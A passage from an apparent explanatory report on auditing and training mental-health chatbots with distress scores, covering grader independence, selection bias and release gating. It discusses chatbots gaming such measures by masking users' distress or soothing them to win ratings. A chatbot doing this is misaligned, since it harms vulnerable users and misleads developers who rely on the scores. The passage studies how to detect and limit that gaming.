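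Schmidgall and colleagues made this kind of comparison by having an AI model from another company grade the simulated interviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, the improvement was 0.270 with a grader from the same model family as the grader used in training, and 0.165 with the independent grader. About 60% of the gain therefore remained under the independent grader. Both graders were language models and could favor the same kinds of answer, so an audit based on people's later outcomes would be a stronger test.

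An audit can lose its independence even if its results are never part of the reward. Suppose a company makes 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the best audit result. If random error in each result has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the winner will look about 0.19 points better than it is, on average. The company can correct this by auditing the chosen version again with new users. Anderson and colleagues also want companies to rerun the same well-being tests after major updates and disclose what each mode is optimized for, which would make it harder to drop an audit that gave an unwelcome result.

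### Keeping distress out of training altogether

If an audit is more trustworthy because nobody trains on it, a developer could keep every measure of distress out of training. The developer would train the chatbot to be accurate, safe and good at finding out what is wrong, and use distress scores only to compare finished versions and choose conversations for people to read. Therapists use session ratings similarly, as a warning that a patient may be getting worse.

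Using follow-up answers to evaluate a model rather than train it makes imperfect measures less dangerous, because a misleading score can distort a release decision but doesn't directly shape every reply. Evaluation also requires far fewer follow-up answers than training, so users would give up less privacy.

However, choosing a version by its distress score is still optimization, though weaker. If versions varied as much as replies do in the numerical model, the best of five would score 2.6 points above average, with about 0.5 points from relief and 2.1 from masking. Compared with picking the best of 100, this cuts both masking and relief by more than half.

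Keeping distress out of the reward also doesn't remove other incentives to soothe people. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings may still learn to do it, because soothed people give a thumbs up. The developer also loses a signal that can teach useful skills. The model trained on EIBench's emotion and relationship scores also improved when tested with a simulator not used in its training.

A compromise is to use the audit only to block releases. A version that leaves people more distressed a week later would not be released, but one that leaves them calmer would get no extra reward. *Echo-N1* found two-valued rewards harder to exploit than finely graded ones, which gives some indirect support for such pass-or-fail judgments. This rule removes the incentive to make users seem ever calmer, but it can still miss harm if people hide their distress from the auditors too.
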